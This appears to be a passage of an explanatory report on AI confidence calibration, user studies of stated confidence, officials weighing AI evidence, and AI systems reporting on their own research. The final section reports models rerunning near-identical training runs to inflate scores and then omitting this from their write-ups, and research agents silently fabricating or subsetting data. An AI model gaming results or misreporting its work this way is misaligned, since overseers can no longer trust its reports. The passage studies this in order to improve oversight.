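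Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model can learn from its own results. Near the training data, it can learn that it tends to get a certain kind of question wrong. On a new topic it can rely only on its own beliefs, and a false belief may be as firm as a true one. They conclude that some confident errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model.

If so, an overseer can't find these errors by asking the model how sure it is or by repeating the question. The unanimous wrong answers in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues show the same weakness in models without this training. Finding such errors requires outside evidence, such as a document, a calculation or an expert. But the models in the experiment were small and had to answer without reasoning. A larger model that works through a problem may sometimes notice a contradiction and become less confident in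 a wrong answer.

### Test questions and open-ended work

Training on test questions gives a model some of the advantages that rain forecasters have, because it answers thousands of similar questions and a program marks each answer immediately. Under these conditions, a small model achieved a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA. Results on other subjects were poorer, much as the St. Louis forecasters had trouble with a kind of forecast they did not make every day.

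Much of the work people give to AI systems can't be scored against a list of correct answers. A lawyer may ask for a summary of the weaknesses in a contract, or a manager for a plan to enter a new market. Some claims in the reply can be checked, but this takes time and expertise, and nobody can say exactly which outcome would make the plan right. Meyer and colleagues checked 100 claims in biographies that models had written and tagged with confidence levels. The stated confidence was only modestly lower for claims that the sources contradicted than for claims that they supported.

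*Position* points out that the right answers used to train a model's calibration have to come from outside the model. Developers will therefore find it easiest to train and test calibration on questions whose answers are easy to check. If the pattern Yax and colleagues found also holds for larger models, a model's confidence in open-ended work will mostly reflect how consistent the model is.

New models also replace old ones quickly, and one model's track record may not apply to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 9 September and GPT-6.2 Astra ten weeks later. The values that Duan and colleagues fitted to one model's phrases partly carried over to other models, but only on a single set of science questions.

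An organisation could build its own record by having experts check a random sample of a model's real work, but the sample would need to be large. If the model's "90 percent" claims are right 90 percent of the time, the share of right claims in a sample of 50 could fall anywhere from about 79 to 100 percent by luck, using the same 99 percent standard as the rain studies. With 1,000 claims, the range would narrow to between 88 and 92 percent, but experts would have to check all 1,000, perhaps before the next model was released.

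## Studies of people who read an AI system's stated confidence

Even well-calibrated stated confidence is useful only if readers understand it and act on it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examined how people interpret the confidence of AI chatbots, using interviews with eight users, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All participants lived in the United States and regularly used chatbots.

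### What users take "confidence" to mean

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with a confidence label or percentage under the reply. They all wanted to know the chatbot's confidence but disagreed about what it meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

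People make a similar mistake when they take a 20 percent chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 20 percent of the area or for 20 percent of the hours. A chatbot might list ten facts about a drug and add "90 percent confident", meaning a 90 percent chance that the whole list is right. A user who thinks the number is the share of correct facts will expect one mistake, although there is probably none. A user who thinks the system has already checked the list won't look for mistakes.

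A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each interpretation is, and the survey didn't measure this. In the survey, 79 percent said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59 percent for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information elsewhere online or read the chatbot's sources. Developers who want users to see a confidence rating will therefore probably have to display it without being asked.

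### A small effect on how people judge an answer

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a houseplant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day. Some participants saw only the answer, and some also saw icons for its sources. The rest saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, as a percentage (85 or 30 percent) or in the wording of an answer with sources.

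On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when they saw high confidence and 3.62 when they saw low confidence, a difference of less than 4 percent of the scale. Someone who understood the percentages as the chance of a correct answer should have rated an answer much higher at 85 percent than at 30. But Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the format. People were also poor at judging the answers, rating correct ones only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones.

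Initial trust was slightly lower with percentages than with labels, though most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. This is not good evidence that labels communicate better, because "30 percent" means the answer is probably wrong, while "low confidence" leaves that open. Lower trust may have been the right response to the number. Trust with either format did not differ significantly from trust with no indicator.

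The participants then learned whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. This is partly to be expected, because a reader who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of whether it is right. The estimate could still affect how much she trusts the next answer, because "30 percent" would at least have warned her that this one might be wrong. But each participant saw only one answer, which is almost no evidence of how well calibrated the chatbot is.

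Trust fell more after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors harshly, and that chatbots should perhaps err on the side of low confidence. However, high confidence had generally received better ratings to begin with, so part of the larger fall may have been a drop to the same level from a higher starting point. Understating confidence would also lead users to spend time checking correct answers.

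The experiment probably underestimates how much these indicators can matter, because participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose. The high and low ratings were also unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

### Longer answers and first-person hedges

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. The researchers showed 301 people answers that three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini) gave to multiple-choice and trivia questions. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct.

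People overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

The overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models were unsure, so that they could test all levels of confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone with a realistic idea of how often these models are right on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy in this study. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at ranking the answers.

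In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues began each answer with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation that followed, leaving it out of some answers. People's estimates rose with the confidence of the wording, but also with the length of the explanation. The longest explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the hedge and answer alone had about nine. People were no better at spotting errors with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with none (0.57).

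The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to the models' internal probabilities. To estimate what would happen if they matched, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to fit the model's probability (low, medium or high). For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a simulation, no participant saw a model that hedged consistently. A real user of such a model might learn over time how reliable each phrase was, so the simulation could understate the benefit.

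However, the better estimates did not lead people to answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. People mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33 percent of the time and the model's was right 39 percent.

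Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that hedges can improve people's answers when people can consult other sources. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and everyone could use any other source. For some participants, half of the search engine's answers, chosen at random, included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…").

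People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the search engine less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. They must have drawn on their own knowledge or on other sources, probably because the hedges prompted them to. The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, and distrust alone can't explain the improvement. If a source is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, a person who rejects some of its answers at random will still be right half the time.

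Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. That alone doesn't prove that "I'm not sure" works better, since a real effect can miss significance by chance. Kim and colleagues also note that first-person wording may make the system seem human and lead people to trust it too much.

Randomly placed hedges would be less useful with a more accurate system. Suppose a user gets the right answer 80 percent of the time when she does her own research. If hedges lead her to do that instead of relying on a system that is right half the time, her accuracy on those questions rises by 30 percentage points. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, her accuracy falls by 15 points. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also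 more likely to reject correct ones. To avoid this loss, a system has to hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Small changes in phrasing may also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
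| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages listed are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the difference between "not sure, maybe" and "sure" is too large to be chance. "I'm not sure" was also the models' most common hedge in the same study. If a model uses it both for wild guesses and for answers that are 60 percent likely to be right, almost everybody will ignore both kinds of answer.

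Developers can attach uncertainty to parts of an answer instead of the whole. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that when people saw uncertainty for individual tokens, they agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting errors. When they saw uncertainty for relations within the answer, they clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking, like the interviewee who took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked.

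None of these experiments gave people a verbal probability with a number beside it, a format that did well in the tests with intelligence and climate reports. They also cover only controlled tasks, where a researcher knows the right answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users type next but reveal little about what they privately believe or later decide.

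### What a number implies about its source

The poets in Kent's office worried that numbers would sound too precise. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) makes a related objection, using the example of an AI company employee who says there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. The employee may mean only a personal judgement, but listeners assume the number comes from an established procedure, because that is how experts produce most of the probabilities the public hears, such as rain forecasts, surgical risks and polls.

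Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who says that a portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the number was the adviser's sincere opinion, because the client trusted it as if it had been calculated. On this view, a speaker can give a number they sincerely believe and still mislead people about its basis.

The essay has no data on what listeners assume, but the objection also applies to AI systems. A chatbot that writes "85 percent" looks like a machine reporting a measurement, but it may have generated the number the same way as the rest of its text. Switching to words may not remove the problem, because the interviewee who believed the system had checked its work was talking about an answer labelled "very confident".

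A source can answer the objection by stating its method and its record. For example, a developer might print under an answer: "In tests on 1,000 similar questions, when this model stated 85 percent confidence, its answer was correct 82 percent of the time." If nobody has tested the model on such questions, the developer could print that instead. Readers would then know whether the number has been checked against results, like a rain forecast, or is a guess, like the adviser's.

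This reply works only where a record exists. There are no past human extinctions to compare with a forecast of 20 percent, so the employee can explain only the reasoning. Valentine suggests adding that no good models exist and that researchers disagree on the background assumptions, but warns that people who quote the number elsewhere rarely include this explanation. A user could likewise paste a chatbot's percentage into an email without the note.

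### Senior officials and AI evidence

Some senior British officials asked for this kind of record when they had to act on AI evidence in an exercise. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how intelligence analysts should present findings that rely on AI. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the report, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published it. The team drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, with evidence that included fictitious results from a machine-learning classifier.

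The officials examined the AI evidence much more critically than they usually do other intelligence. They were more willing to trust AI to detect an event than to explain why it happened, and they wanted sources that did not depend on AI to confirm its results. A minority asked how the system had performed in the past, how experts had evaluated it and what data its developers had trained it on. Others couldn't have used such details. One official said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to decide. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the rest out of parts of it.

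Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA, which publishes the Probability Yardstick, write guidance with standard terms for the limitations of AI evidence. They also proposed keeping reports readable for non-specialists and providing technical details on request. This would suit both groups in the exercise, but the officials who know least about AI are also the least likely to request those details.

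Under their proposal, an analyst would use a system's technical measures, such as its error rates, to rate its accuracy and how consistently it has performed. She would combine these two ratings into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help her choose the Yardstick term and the statement of analytic confidence.

Readers could count the same weakness twice when an analyst states both a likelihood and a confidence level. Suppose a classifier that is known to make mistakes labels a video as fake. Because of those mistakes, the analyst writes "likely" instead of "highly likely" and adds that her confidence is low. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, people treated low confidence partly as a second statement about likelihood. A minister who does the same will lower the probability again for errors the analyst has already taken into account. The analyst could prevent this by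 adding that "likely" already allows for the classifier's error rate.

The recommendation of standard terms is based on what officials said they needed. The team did not test whether any particular terms would help officials understand the evidence or make better decisions. The participants knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual. Hughes and colleagues also expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became more familiar.

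Standard terms would also have to specify the event, as in warnings of attacks. An overseer who reads that a new model poses a "low" risk of causing a serious incident can work out the combined risk from ten such models only if the developer states what number "low" stands for, what kind of incident it refers to and what period it covers.

### When AI systems report on their own research

Overseers increasingly have to assess long pieces of work in which an AI system describes what it did and how well it went. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such work, in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training AI models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

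Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both nevertheless reported inflated results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

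Suppose a new method makes no difference, and scores vary randomly between runs, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average. A model that reports only this run can truthfully state that the new method scored 1.5 points above the old method's average. Asking the model how confident it is in that score would not reveal the problem, because the score is real and the reader still doesn't know about the other nine runs.

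The write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye found that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. This problem differs from poor calibration, because a report can mislead even when every statement in it is true and expressed with appropriate confidence.

Owen and Bye leave open whether the models intended to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently, but an overseer can see that the reports were unreliable in any case. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that two systems that carry out research and write papers without human help also left out important facts. Both sometimes created artificial data or used only part of the data they had received, without saying so in their papers. The study also checked whether the systems looked at the test data in advance, and neither did.

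Jack Clark's newsletter quotes researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who argue that a confident wrong number from an AI agent is worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference". Someone who receives only the final report can't compare it with the work behind it. Epoch AI's researchers could, because they had the transcripts and the results of the runs. They also had a human result as a standard independent of the models.

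*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used another outside check. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' work and rejected both attempts, although the agents had completed all of the engineering without help. The judges knew the questions well, so they could assess whether the agents had made progress without relying on the agents' own account. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but this kind of check also works for research that has no answer key.

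Such checks take a lot of work, and Owen and Bye point out that having to verify everything reduces the value of using AI for research. An overseer with many similar reports could check a random sample instead. If 5 percent of the reports are misleading and a careful check always detects them, checking 20 reports has a 64 percent chance of catching at least one, and checking 60 has a 95 percent chance. The sample has to be random because an overseer who checks only the reports in which the system expresses doubt will miss those in which it confidently presents the best of ten runs.
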